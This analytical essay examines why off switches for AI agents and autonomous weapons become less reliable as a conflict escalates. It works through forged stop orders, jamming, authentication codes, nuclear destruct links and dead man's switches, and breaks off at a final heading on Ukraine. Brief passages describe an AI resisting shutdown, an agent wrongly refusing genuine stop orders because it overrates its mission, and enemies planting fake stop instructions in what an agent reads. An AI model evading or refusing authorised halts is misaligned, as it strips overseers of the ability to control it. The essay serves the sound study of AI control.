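# Why a reliable off switch for AI is harder to design as a conflict escalates

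## What an off switch is, and the argument that war weakens it

An off switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any arrangement that lets authorised people halt the system while it is running. For a chatbot in a company's data centre, an engineer can cut the power or withdraw the passwords and permissions that the software uses. For an armed drone, a soldier has to send a coded radio message from a distance. The switch also includes the people who watch the system, the link that carries their order and the rules on who may give one, since a failure in any of these can leave the system running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats stopping as an institutional practice, with the button as one part of it.

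An off switch often works well in ordinary conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that operators can disconnect a model that runs on known hardware. They see difficulty when the dangerous activity spreads beyond one machine, or when people depend on the system too heavily to turn it off. War adds an opponent who gains by breaking the switch or by pressing it. According to the argument that war weakens off switches, this opponent, together with the speed and rivalry of a conflict, makes a halt least reliable when a failure to halt would do the most harm.

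### Agents, autonomy and the loop

The AI systems discussed here act in the world as well as produce text. Perez defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. It can do this because its makers have given it tools such as code, browsers and outside services. Autonomy is the degree to which a system works without a person. It ranges from a tool that proposes actions for a person's approval to a system that runs continuously, subject only to a human override.

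Armed forces divide the scale by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American categories:

- With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only the targets that a person has selected.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets, while operators can monitor it and halt an engagement.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

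An off switch plays a different role in each case. With a human in the loop, doing nothing already prevents an attack, at least until launch. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the operator protects against a bad engagement by halting the weapon in time. A weapon with the human out of the loop may still have a stop link, but it doesn't need the link for normal operation, so a broken link can go unnoticed until someone tries to use it.

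Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms. A weapon can also be autonomous without modern AI. According to a background essay from the Hoover Institution (2025), the Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's close-in guns contain none, yet can engage targets unaided if their operators allow it. Newer equipment extends the same idea. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives the example of Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026 and which tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would widen the definition to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system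 in its own right. On that view, a commander who halts one drone may have stopped very little of the weapon system, because the software that picks the targets is still running.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict. Strategists picture it as a ladder, on which leaders can pause at each rung and decide whether to climb further. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), AI-backed hostile activity short of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the rungs between. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons fighting one another could escalate violence before people can intervene, and that full automation removes restraints present in older wars, such as soldiers who refused orders or grew tired.

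These are forecasts, and the record from Ukraine is more mixed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes the push towards autonomous drones to jamming, which blocks radio signals, and to the race between the two sides. Yet human pilots still fly most of the drones remotely, and weapons that identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. Still, in December 2026 Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was already setting deadlines for an autonomous warfare command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months before.

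### Six steps between a danger and a halt

Researchers usually divide control into a few functions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, while Sienicki and Sienicki use detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. When the system is far away and an enemy is near, intervening has several parts, any of which can fail on its own.

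In a hypothetical case, a navy posts a group of autonomous armed boats at a harbour mouth, and their targeting software starts classifying fishing vessels as hostile. Six things have to happen in sequence to stop the boats.

1. Someone notices the danger. An officer has to see the wrong classifications and recognise them as an error, which is hard if the boats report only that they are tracking hostile craft.
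2. Someone with authority decides to stop. The officer may need a superior's permission, and the superior may fear leaving the harbour open.
3. The stop order, the message that tells the boats to halt, goes out and arrives. Jamming can prevent this.
4. The boats accept the order as genuine. An enemy can also forge messages, which engineers call spoofing, so the boats check each order for a valid code.
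5. The boats obey. The software has to act on the order it has accepted, and a fault can prevent that. A sufficiently capable system might also work to avoid the halt, a possibility that researchers study as the shutdown problem.
6. The boats reach a safe state, a condition in which they do no further harm and expose nobody to new harm. A boat that merely cuts its engines may drift, armed, into a shipping lane.

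The last of these is law in the EU, where the AI Act, as Perez quotes it, requires that a high-risk system be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". That phrase is hard to apply to a weapon. A missile defence battery that stops firing harms nobody directly, but it leaves the people it was protecting exposed.

A break anywhere in the chain causes a missed stop, in which the system keeps going even though an authorised person ordered a halt, or would have ordered one if they could. The check on whether an order is genuine can also fail by accepting a forged one. The boats then make a false stop, a halt that no authorised person wanted, and the enemy sails into the harbour.

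An off switch that depends on six steps is less reliable than any one of them, even when each step is reliable. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100, the chance that all six succeed is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Now suppose that war lowers the chance of success at every step, and most of all at delivery of the order.

| Step | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Decide to stop | 0.99 | 0.90 |
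| Send the order so that it arrives | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Accept it as genuine | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Obey it | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reach a safe state | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All six | about 0.94 | about 0.45 |

All of these numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Each wartime step works at least seven times in ten, yet the switch as a whole fails more often than it works. Hardening the radio enough to bring delivery, the weakest step, back to 0.99 would raise the switch's overall reliability only to about 64% if the other steps stayed the same.

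Multiplying also assumes that the steps fail independently, which would be false if an enemy struck several at once. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, quotes a list of possible causes of failure that includes human error, degraded communications and enemy cyber attack. Human error mostly affects noticing and deciding, and degraded communications affect delivery. But a cyber attack on a headquarters could stop the officers who watch the boats from seeing them and cut the officers' radio link in the same minute.

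If the steps may not fail independently, the six wartime figures show only that the switch would work between 28% and 70% of the time. The separate chances of failure add up to 72%, so the switch would work 28% of the time if no two failures coincided. It would work 70% of the time if every other failure happened only when the order was not getting through anyway. Clustered failures can therefore make the chain more reliable than multiplying the six figures suggests, provided each figure stays the same. In a real attack the figures would change, because the attacker would push several of them down together.

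Clustering matters most when a system relies on backups. If two radio links each work 70% of the time and fail independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one gets through. If a single jammer blocks both, the second link doesn't help. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that safeguards that look separate may fail together when they share communications, infrastructure or sources of information, so tracing what they depend on is more informative than counting them.

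### The Future of Life Institute's version, and five premises

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, made an early version of the argument in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers. It predicted that designers would make autonomous weapons "extremely difficult to simply 'turn off'" so that an enemy could not thwart them, and that people could plausibly lose control of a war as a result. The institute added that this risk exists even with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and grows as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous.

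That passage contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that owners will harden their systems against being stopped. This would be true even of a quite stupid machine, since a sealed case and a coded radio require no intelligence from the weapon. The second is that the danger grows as systems become more intelligent and more autonomous. The passage gives no mechanism for this, though elsewhere on the same page the institute imagines a superintelligent system treating human attempts to stop it as a threat. The second claim also groups intelligence with autonomy, although a system can have much of one and little of the other. Patriot has considerable autonomy and no modern AI, while a model that only answers questions can be very capable with little autonomy. Greater autonomy takes people away from the places where they would notice a fault, whereas greater intelligence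 might give a system ways around the halt itself.

On hardening, the official record partly bears the institute out. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the consequences of interference by unauthorised parties. In the same document, however, it requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a system's functions, and the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. American policy therefore asks for a weapon that an enemy cannot stop and its owner can. The institute's prediction needs a further step, from resistance against the enemy to resistance against everyone. Designers might take that step by accident, as a side effect of the locks, or on purpose, because a weaker switch wins battles. The two routes call for different remedies,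 so it helps to keep them apart when restating the whole argument:

1. Guarding against forged stop orders makes real ones likelier to fail.
2. Stop orders often cannot arrive in time.
3. Rivalry rewards owners who weaken the switch.
4. Authority to stop the system is divided or contested.
5. More capable systems may resist a stop.

The trade-off over forged orders exists even without bad faith. In the harbour, stricter code checks keep out the enemy's forgeries but also reject the navy's own order when its code is out of date or the message is garbled. The size of the trade-off depends on the engineering, and a good enough code might make it very small.

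Blocked signals and slow human decisions can both make a stop order arrive too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, because an operator with less time can become a rubber stamp. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, presumably because they may have to act in under five seconds, so the problem of late stop orders remains for those systems.

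Rivalry may give owners several motives to weaken the switch deliberately. One is that unpredictable behaviour is an advantage against another autonomous weapon, according to *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), also from the Future of Life Institute. But officers who cannot predict their own boats will struggle to tell a clever manoeuvre from a malfunction, and the chain then fails at its first step even though the radio works.

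Divided authority raises the question of who counts as a principal, a person or body whose orders the system should obey. A military AI system may have a manufacturer, an operator, a commander and a government behind it, and they may disagree about whether to halt it. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 already prevents an AI company from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model from military use, even when it has safety concerns.

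Unlike the other four, resistance by the system itself has no direct connection to war, since a capable agent with a reason to keep running would have that reason in peacetime too. Using it to support a conclusion about escalation requires further evidence, such as evidence that a worsening conflict pushes states to field more capable systems, with wider permissions and less supervision, than they would otherwise accept. The other four connect to conflict more directly, but they too require evidence that the off switch gets weaker as the fighting escalates.

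Any of the premises could be false while the others hold. Jamming can block a stop order even when the machine is obedient and its owner wants the order to work, and a system that resists shutdown would be dangerous even with a perfect radio link and a single undisputed commander. Refuting one premise therefore does not refute the whole argument, and proving one does not show that the others add anything to it. Each has to be tested separately. Engineering models and the behaviour of deployed weapons provide evidence about forged and late orders, the history of arms competition about rivalry, law and chains of command about authority, and experiments on current AI models about resistance.

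## False stops and missed stops when an enemy can use the switch

The first premise is that guarding a system against forged stop orders makes real ones more likely to fail. The navy could program its harbour boats to obey every stop order, which would let the enemy halt them too, or to ignore every stop order, which would leave nobody able to halt them. Checking each order is a compromise between the two, and how strict the check should be depends on how common forgeries are and how much harm comes from obeying a forged order or rejecting a real one.

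Forged stop orders are much older than AI. In October 1943 the Royal Air Force began using German speakers to impersonate German air-defence officers over the radio. The impersonators cancelled real instructions and could send night-fighter pilots elsewhere or tell them to land at once. When the Luftwaffe replaced its male controllers with women, the British used German-speaking women too.

A more recent case involved a switch with no check at all. Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a radio signal called "radio-stop". In August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, and a simple walkie-talkie seemed to be enough to send them, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* quotes a Polish official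 who linked the disruption to a wider Russian effort to destabilise the country. But Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland’s train system* (2023) reports that two men were arrested, one of them a police officer, and that a cybersecurity website thought the disruption was probably a prank.

A brake that anyone can trigger makes sense on a peacetime railway, because a false stop delays passengers by some hours while a missed one can cause a collision. It makes less sense when the same railway carries Western support to Ukraine and a hostile state gains from every delay.

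### When an order is worth obeying

A short calculation makes the bargain exact. Suppose a stop order reaches the boats, and let p be the chance that it is genuine. If the boats refuse, they make a missed stop whenever the order was genuine, so refusing costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a missed stop. If they obey, they make a false stop whenever the order was false, which costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false stop. Obeying a real order and refusing a false one count as free. The boats should therefore obey when

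p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Suppose that in peacetime 2% of stop orders are false, a missed stop does 100 units of harm and a false stop does 10. Ignoring an order then does 98 units of harm on average and obeying it does 0.2, so the boats should obey. Now suppose that in war the enemy sends half of all stop orders, and a false stop does 1,000 units of harm because it opens the harbour to attack. Ignoring an order then does 50 units of harm on average and obeying it does 500, so the boats should ignore stop orders, even though half of them come from their own commander.

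The numbers are invented, but they allow some useful variations.

| Case | False orders | Missed stop costs | False stop costs | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of obeying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2% | 100 | 10 | 98 | 0.2 | Obey |
| War | 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | Refuse |
| War, but forgeries stay rare | 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 98 | 20 | Obey |
| War, with strong codes | 0.0001% | 100 | 1,000 | about 100 | 0.001 | Obey |
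| War, with a costlier missed stop | 50% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 | Obey |

The switch fails in the wartime case because forged stop orders have become both more common and more harmful. Neither change alone would reverse the peacetime answer that the boats should obey. If forgeries stay rare, the boats should obey even though a false stop does more harm. If half the orders are forged but a false stop still does only 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 from obeying and 50 from refusing.

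The last row shows that escalation does not always favour refusal. A false stop does more harm as the fighting gets worse, but a missed stop may too. If the boats are about to fire on a warship from a neutral nuclear power, failing to halt them could be far worse than leaving the harbour open for an hour. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two harms, and escalation alone does not determine which grows faster.

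The boats may also have a better option than obeying or refusing. Suppose they can cease fire, hold their positions and ask for confirmation, with a loss of 20 whether the order was real or fake. That is lower than both 50 and 500 in the wartime case, provided that an answer arrives and settles whether the order was genuine, but jamming can block it.

### Codes that prove where an order came from

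Authentication, a check that a message really comes from its claimed sender, makes forgeries rare among the orders that the boats accept. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security textbook, gives a toy example. A commander and a subordinate agree that every genuine order will be a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An even number means "attack Russia" and an odd one means "attack China". An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order.

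That protection fails after one use. If the enemy intercepts the number 12, which orders an attack on Russia, and adds 337, they get 349, a valid order to attack China. This works every time, even though the enemy never learns the secret remainder. A longer number makes guessing harder, and using a new secret for each message keeps an intercepted order from helping the enemy forge the next one.

If authentication reduces the share of accepted orders that are false to one in a million, the boats should obey again, as in the table. Refusing would be better only if a false stop were more than about a million times as harmful as a missed one.

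Codes can cause missed stops, because a tired officer may mistype one or lose it in a fire. According to the textbook chapter, American weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable under battlefield conditions. Suppose the code check wrongly rejects 5% of genuine stop orders. In the wartime example, half the orders are genuine and each missed stop is a loss of 100 units, so these rejections cause an average loss of 2.5 units per order. Without codes, the best available policy was to ignore every order, with an average loss of 50 units.

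So the first premise is true only in comparison with a system that obeys stop orders from anyone. If forgery is so common that a sensible designer would otherwise have the boats ignore all stop orders, adding a code check raises the share of real orders that succeed from zero to 95%.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

The United States decided against a mechanism for stopping its nuclear missiles in flight. The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, notes that nobody could recall the intercontinental missiles of the late 1950s and after once they were launched. The technology to destroy them in flight already existed. Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if the missile went off course.

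Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quote Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* on the decision. Schlosser writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to put the explosives on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets "might find a way to detonate them all in midflight". General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, objected that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon.

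In the rule's terms, Strategic Air Command put an enormous value on F, since the country might lose its whole missile force to one stolen code at the moment of war. It also treated p as small, as though it would hardly ever need to destroy an American missile. The physicist Frankel (1990) disputed the second judgement in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. Looking back on the Cold War, Frankel thought an unauthorised launch might have been about as likely as an authorised one, yet governments had spent almost nothing on ways to undo an unauthorised launch.

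The same armed forces trusted codes to *start* a nuclear attack. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls an alert in an underground launch centre in Montana when the two-man crew took the launch keys and the codes for authenticating a launch order from a safe. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe the governing standard as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always launch when the president orders it and must never launch without that order or by accident. Failing to launch when ordered resembles a missed stop, and launching without an order or by accident resembles a false stop.

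One plausible reason for the difference in trust is that the Soviet Union had little to gain by forging an order to fire American missiles at itself, but a great deal to gain by forging one to destroy them. Another is that a launch order went to two officers who had to turn their keys, whereas a destruct order would go straight to a machine.

But fear of forgery may not have been the whole reason. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s, told The Real News Network that bomber crews then had no authenticated stop order either, although their flights took hours. The usual justification was that the Russians might learn the code. But Air Force officers told Ellsberg they were really worried that a president might lose his nerve, or accept a Soviet surrender, while the bombers were on their way.

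This is one man's recollection, decades later, of what officers said about bombers, and it doesn't prove that Strategic Air Command had the same motive with missiles. If Strategic Air Command did have that motive, better codes would not have helped, because the officers were worried about *genuine* orders.

### Frankel's destruct link

Frankel set out to show that a missile could carry a destruct mechanism that an enemy could not use. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any of its own weapons launched by accident or without authorisation. Frankel searched military and contractors' archives and found no official study of how either country would do so after launch. Frankel called the proposed mechanism a "destructive action link".

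1. Early-warning satellites and sensors near the silos detect the launch and alert a control centre.
2. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether anyone authorised this one. If they pass that authority down the chain of command in a crisis, they pass down the authority to destroy as well.
3. The control centre sends the destruct code, a random string of 32 ones and zeros. Satellites relay it, because the curve of the Earth blocks a direct signal. By Frankel's calculation a 12-watt transmitter is enough to broadcast 50 different codes six times each within ten minutes.
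4. A receiver on the missile compares the string with one in its memory. If every digit matches, it destroys the warhead, preferably in a way that the threatened country can observe, so that it doesn't retaliate.

The control centre sends a random string because, if it encrypted the words "destroy the weapon", an enemy who intercepted the message might use it to break the cipher and read later ones. A random number that both ends have agreed on beforehand doesn't help codebreakers, and intercepting one reveals nothing about the next.

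An enemy could still try to guess the right string. There are about 4.3 billion strings of 32 binary digits, and Frankel acknowledged that a computer might broadcast all of them in a few seconds. The missile therefore accepts only a limited number of tries. If it accepts 100, the enemy's chance of guessing correctly is about 2 in 100 million.

The figure of 2 in 100 million is the chance that an attack succeeds, not the share of accepted orders that are false. If only one launch in a thousand ever needed stopping, and the enemy used all 100 tries on every launch, about one accepted order in 43,000 would be a forgery. That is still excellent, but it is much higher than the chance of a successful attack because genuine orders are so rare. Without the limit on tries, an enemy could succeed every time.

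Theft is harder to rule out than guessing. Frankel proposed changing the codes periodically and encrypting each new one before sending it to the control centre. Each code could also be split into m pieces, so that no single centre holds a complete code, and the system could accept any n of them.

*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a geometric way to do this, which the cryptographers Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. The secret is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each keyholder receives one other point on the line. Any two keyholders can draw the line and find the secret, but one alone cannot.

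Splitting a code among several keyholders can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a single keyholder has a 1% chance of losing the code to a spy and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the order must go out. With three such keyholders, any two of whom can authorize the order, a spy succeeds about 0.03% of the time and the real order fails about 2.8% of the time. The navy or air force gets both better security against forgeries and more reliable real orders, which the first premise treats as a trade-off. As with backup radio links, the gain in reliability shrinks if one bomb can hit all three keyholders' headquarters.

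Frankel accepted that no principle could guarantee zero risk of espionage, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". The design therefore includes a second message, the "disable code", which turns off the destruct mechanism so that nobody can turn it on again remotely. The mechanism stays active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders have irrevocably decided to launch, they can send the disable code, even before the launch order, and a stolen destruct code will then have no effect.

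Frankel seems to have been right that cryptography can make a stop order extremely hard to forge. That protection has improved since 1990, because longer codes take almost no extra resources. But the design also lets leaders remove the switch at the highest stage of a conflict, when the harm from a false stop looks unlimited to them. Missiles launched after that can't be stopped, even if there is a surrender or a change of mind.

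Frankel made an exception that softens this for launch on warning, which leaders order because their sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. In that case the control centre should keep the destruct mechanism active, giving leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack is real. The exception covers what von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, regards as the main danger, an authorised but mistaken launch by a president who had less than ten minutes to decide. It works only if the people holding the disable code do not send it while they still believe the warning.

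The disable code is also a new target. An officer who had obtained it and launched without permission could make the missile unstoppable. Frankel suggested keeping the code high in the chain of command even when leaders had delegated launch authority.

Retired submarine commanders also told Frankel they worried that extra equipment might make the weapons less reliable. Another objection was that a president who could destroy missiles in flight might be readier to launch them as a bluff, though Frankel thought that unlikely given the record of the previous 40 years.

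Allen and Levin revived the proposal in 2024, when the United States still had no such mechanism. They want a one-way radio link with codes that crews load just before launch, and they believe that officials have grossly underestimated modern security. But *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM* (Borja, 2020) cites a 2018 finding by congressional auditors that testers had taken control of new American weapon systems with fairly simple tools, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. The auditors' study included nuclear systems. Even a 32-digit code gives no protection against someone who can read it off a badly protected computer.

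### What is different about an AI system

A missile flies once, so its destruct code needs to work only once, but operators may halt and restart an AI agent hundreds of times, and an eavesdropper can record each stop order. If the agent always halts on the same code, anyone who has recorded it can replay it. Using a fresh code for every order, as in the toy example, prevents this, but the agent will then reject a genuine order if crashes, restarts or lost messages put it out of sync with the operator.

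If all twenty boats guarding a harbour accept the same stop code, a spy who steals it can halt them all. Losing twenty boats at once may be much worse than losing one boat on twenty occasions, since nineteen boats can still guard the harbour. Giving each boat its own code limits the damage from a theft, but a commander who wants to halt the fleet must then get twenty separate orders through. The designers of American nuclear locks faced the same problem in the 1960s, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. They did not want every weapon to share one code, because a maintenance worker might see it, so they considered giving each small batch its own code.

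An enemy can also capture a boat and take it apart, a risk that nuclear engineers planned for early on. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a safety review of the Minuteman missile, recommended that codes at the launch site erase themselves as soon as anyone got inside critical equipment. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a later control device that destroys itself when threatened. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive the blast, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart.

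An AI system can verify orders without holding a secret. The operator signs each order with a private key, and the system checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. An enemy who captures one boat therefore can't use it to forge orders to the others. Digital signatures don't help the owner stop the captured boat, because the captor can remove the check.

Signatures don't protect against an officer who has been deceived. Cortino and Murphy list AI-enabled deception among the threats that American nuclear command systems must withstand. If a fake video feed convinces the harbour commander that the boats are shelling a ferry, the commander will send a genuine stop order that passes every check.

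The largest difference arises when the software itself has to judge whether an order is real. Frankel's receiver only compares two strings, so the chance of a successful forgery is easy to calculate. An AI agent that reads emails, documents and web pages may find a stop instruction in any of them, and an enemy may have planted it. Frankel's arithmetic still applies if a separate device verifies a signature and cuts the agent's power, because the agent doesn't have to judge the message. But if the agent has to judge the message by its wording and context, an enemy only needs a convincing fake, and can test attempts on a captured copy until one works. Nobody can give that risk a figure like 2 in 100 million, and only experiments can show how well current models distinguish verified stop requests from planted ones.

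The first premise also has the most force here. Training an agent to distrust planted stop orders may teach it to distrust real ones, particularly those sent in a hurry by an unfamiliar officer. The agent would also have to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Even if an order is 99% likely to be genuine and a missed stop would do 100 units of harm, an agent following the rule would refuse the order if it put the harm from a false stop above 9,900 units. An agent that overrates the importance of its own mission could easily make that estimate.

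## When no order arrives in time

A code can protect a stop order only if the order reaches the system. The second premise is that stop orders often can't arrive in time, mainly because the radio link can fail or the harm can happen faster than people can react. Either way, the outcome depends on what the designers programmed the system to do without an order. For a broken link, engineers have to choose a default on silence, which is what the system does when it loses contact with its operators.

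### What silence should mean

Suppose the harbour boats lose contact with the navy. The navy may be trying to halt them, or it may want them to go on guarding the harbour. Let s be the chance that the navy would order a halt if it could get through. If the boats carry on, the average cost is s × M, where M is again the harm from a missed stop. If they halt, the average cost is (1 − s) × F, where F is the harm from a false stop. Halting is the better default when

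s > F / (M + F).

With the invented peacetime figures used for forged orders, where M is 100 and F is 10, the boats should halt if there is more than a 9% chance that the navy wants them to. With the wartime figures, where F is 1,000, they should halt only if that chance is above 91%.

Authentication can prove where an order came from, but it can't show why none has arrived. A broken aerial, a jammer, a bombed headquarters and a navy's deliberate decision to stop transmitting can all leave the boats with the same silence. A good receiver may detect jamming, because a jammer fills the channel with noise. Detecting it would show that an enemy wants the link cut, but not what the navy would have ordered.

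Designers have roughly four defaults to choose from, and each gives a jammer something different.

| Default on silence | What the boats do | What a jammer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Cease fire and hold still | An undefended harbour |
| Return | Sail back to base | An undefended harbour, and a chance to misdirect the boats on the way |
| Continue | Keep guarding under their last instructions | Boats that nobody can call off |
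| Attack | Fire on targets chosen in advance | The attack itself, which may deter the jamming |

Returning to base depends on navigation, which an enemy can also disrupt. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's link to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, so the attack he described is plausible but unproven.

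American policy limits when a weapon that has lost contact may keep fighting. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting targets that an operator hadn't already selected if they lost communications. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires a weapon that selects its own targets to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator. If jamming blocks those instructions, the weapon should break off. While it stays within its limits, however, the rule lets it keep fighting without contact. The directive also requires that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, but this is of little use if the weapon is out of reach and can't receive the order.

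### The dead man's switch

A dead man's switch halts a machine when a person stops signalling. Some train drivers, for example, have to keep a pedal pressed, and the train brakes if they collapse. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a version for an advanced AI agent. An operations centre periodically sends the agent a new message that permits it to keep pursuing its normal goal. The centre signs each message with a private key that the agent doesn't know. If the messages stop arriving, the agent behaves as though someone had pressed its stop button. People can also trigger this deliberately by telling the centre to stop sending.

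This removes the weakest step in the harbour example, because no stop order has to get through. It also makes cheating difficult, since an agent would have to crack or steal the key and then build a fake centre to keep itself running. Holtman thinks it is usually more dangerous for an attack to make the agent silently disable its button than to make it press the button. That is reasonable for the paper's main example, a car factory, where an unwanted press reduces production somewhat, but in the harbour an unwanted press lets the enemy in.

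A jammer can stop the boats without the key by blocking their permissions, and one strong transmitter might do that to every boat in range. The whole force would then halt at once, even though every boat is working as designed.

Designers also have to decide how long the boats should go without a message before they stop. Suppose headquarters sends a permission every second, and ordinary interference destroys 30% of them at random. If the boats halt after five missed messages in a row, they will stop by mistake about every ten minutes on average. If they wait for 20, this will happen about once in 1,300 years. The extra 15 seconds nearly eliminate mistaken stops from random interference, but a jammer that blocks every message can still halt the boats in 20 seconds.

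The navy could lengthen the window to six hours. The enemy would then have to jam for six hours, which gives the navy time to find and destroy the transmitter. But the navy might also have to wait six hours if it wanted to halt the boats by withholding permissions. Adding an ordinary stop order to the dead man's switch would avoid the wait when the link is clear, but not when the enemy is jamming it.

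In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014), the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed a very slow dead man's switch for exported weapons. The insurgent group ISIS had just captured American-supplied tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft guns from the Iraqi army in Mosul. Zittrain suggested giving such weapons an expiry date, after which they would work only if they received a coded "renew" signal from a satellite. Renewal would be routine unless the weapon had been stolen. The army that bought the weapons, the government that supplied them, or even the UN Security Council could control the switch.

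Zittrain worried that the switch might fail when someone needed it and, worse, that an enemy might hack it. Zittrain noted that tanks start without a key because keys are too easy to lose on a battlefield.

After Schneier (2014) drew attention to the proposal in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, a reader named John Schilling objected that satellite signals could be jammed. He was responding mainly to a related idea that Zittrain had mentioned, giving Syrian rebels anti-aircraft missiles that would use satellite positioning to work only in Syria. Schilling pointed out that a satellite jammer cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars. If the missiles were fail-safe and stopped working without a signal, the Syrian government could disable all of them from a distance. If they were fail-deadly and kept working, a terrorist could carry one to Newark, switch on a jammer and fire it.

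The objection is strongest when the weapon needs a signal at the moment of firing. With a renewal window of a month, a jammer would have to block every renewal attempt for weeks. But a thief could use the weapon until the month ran out. ISIS, for example, soon used captured equipment against Kurdish forces at the Mosul Dam. A friendly garrison under siege for longer than the window might also lose the use of its weapons when it needed them most. Schilling also objected that missiles can sit in a bunker for 20 years with the power completely off, so nothing would keep the timer running.

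The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter, in which silence from leaders helped to trigger a nuclear attack. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in detail in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Perimeter went on duty in 1985, and leaders could activate it in a crisis. If they then stopped communicating and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version without people and rejected it. The evidence for human officers in the system is better than for the self-firing machine that popular accounts often describe. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said publicly that Perimeter was still on duty.

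A fail-deadly default discourages an enemy from attacking the links, because killing the leadership no longer prevents retaliation. Yet even Perimeter's designers required advance permission and signs of nuclear explosions as well as silence. The harbour boats could follow a similar rule and, after losing contact, fire only if another vessel attacks them. That makes a halt less dangerous for the harbour, though an enemy could still start a battle by jamming the link and firing a few shots from a stolen fishing boat.

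### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

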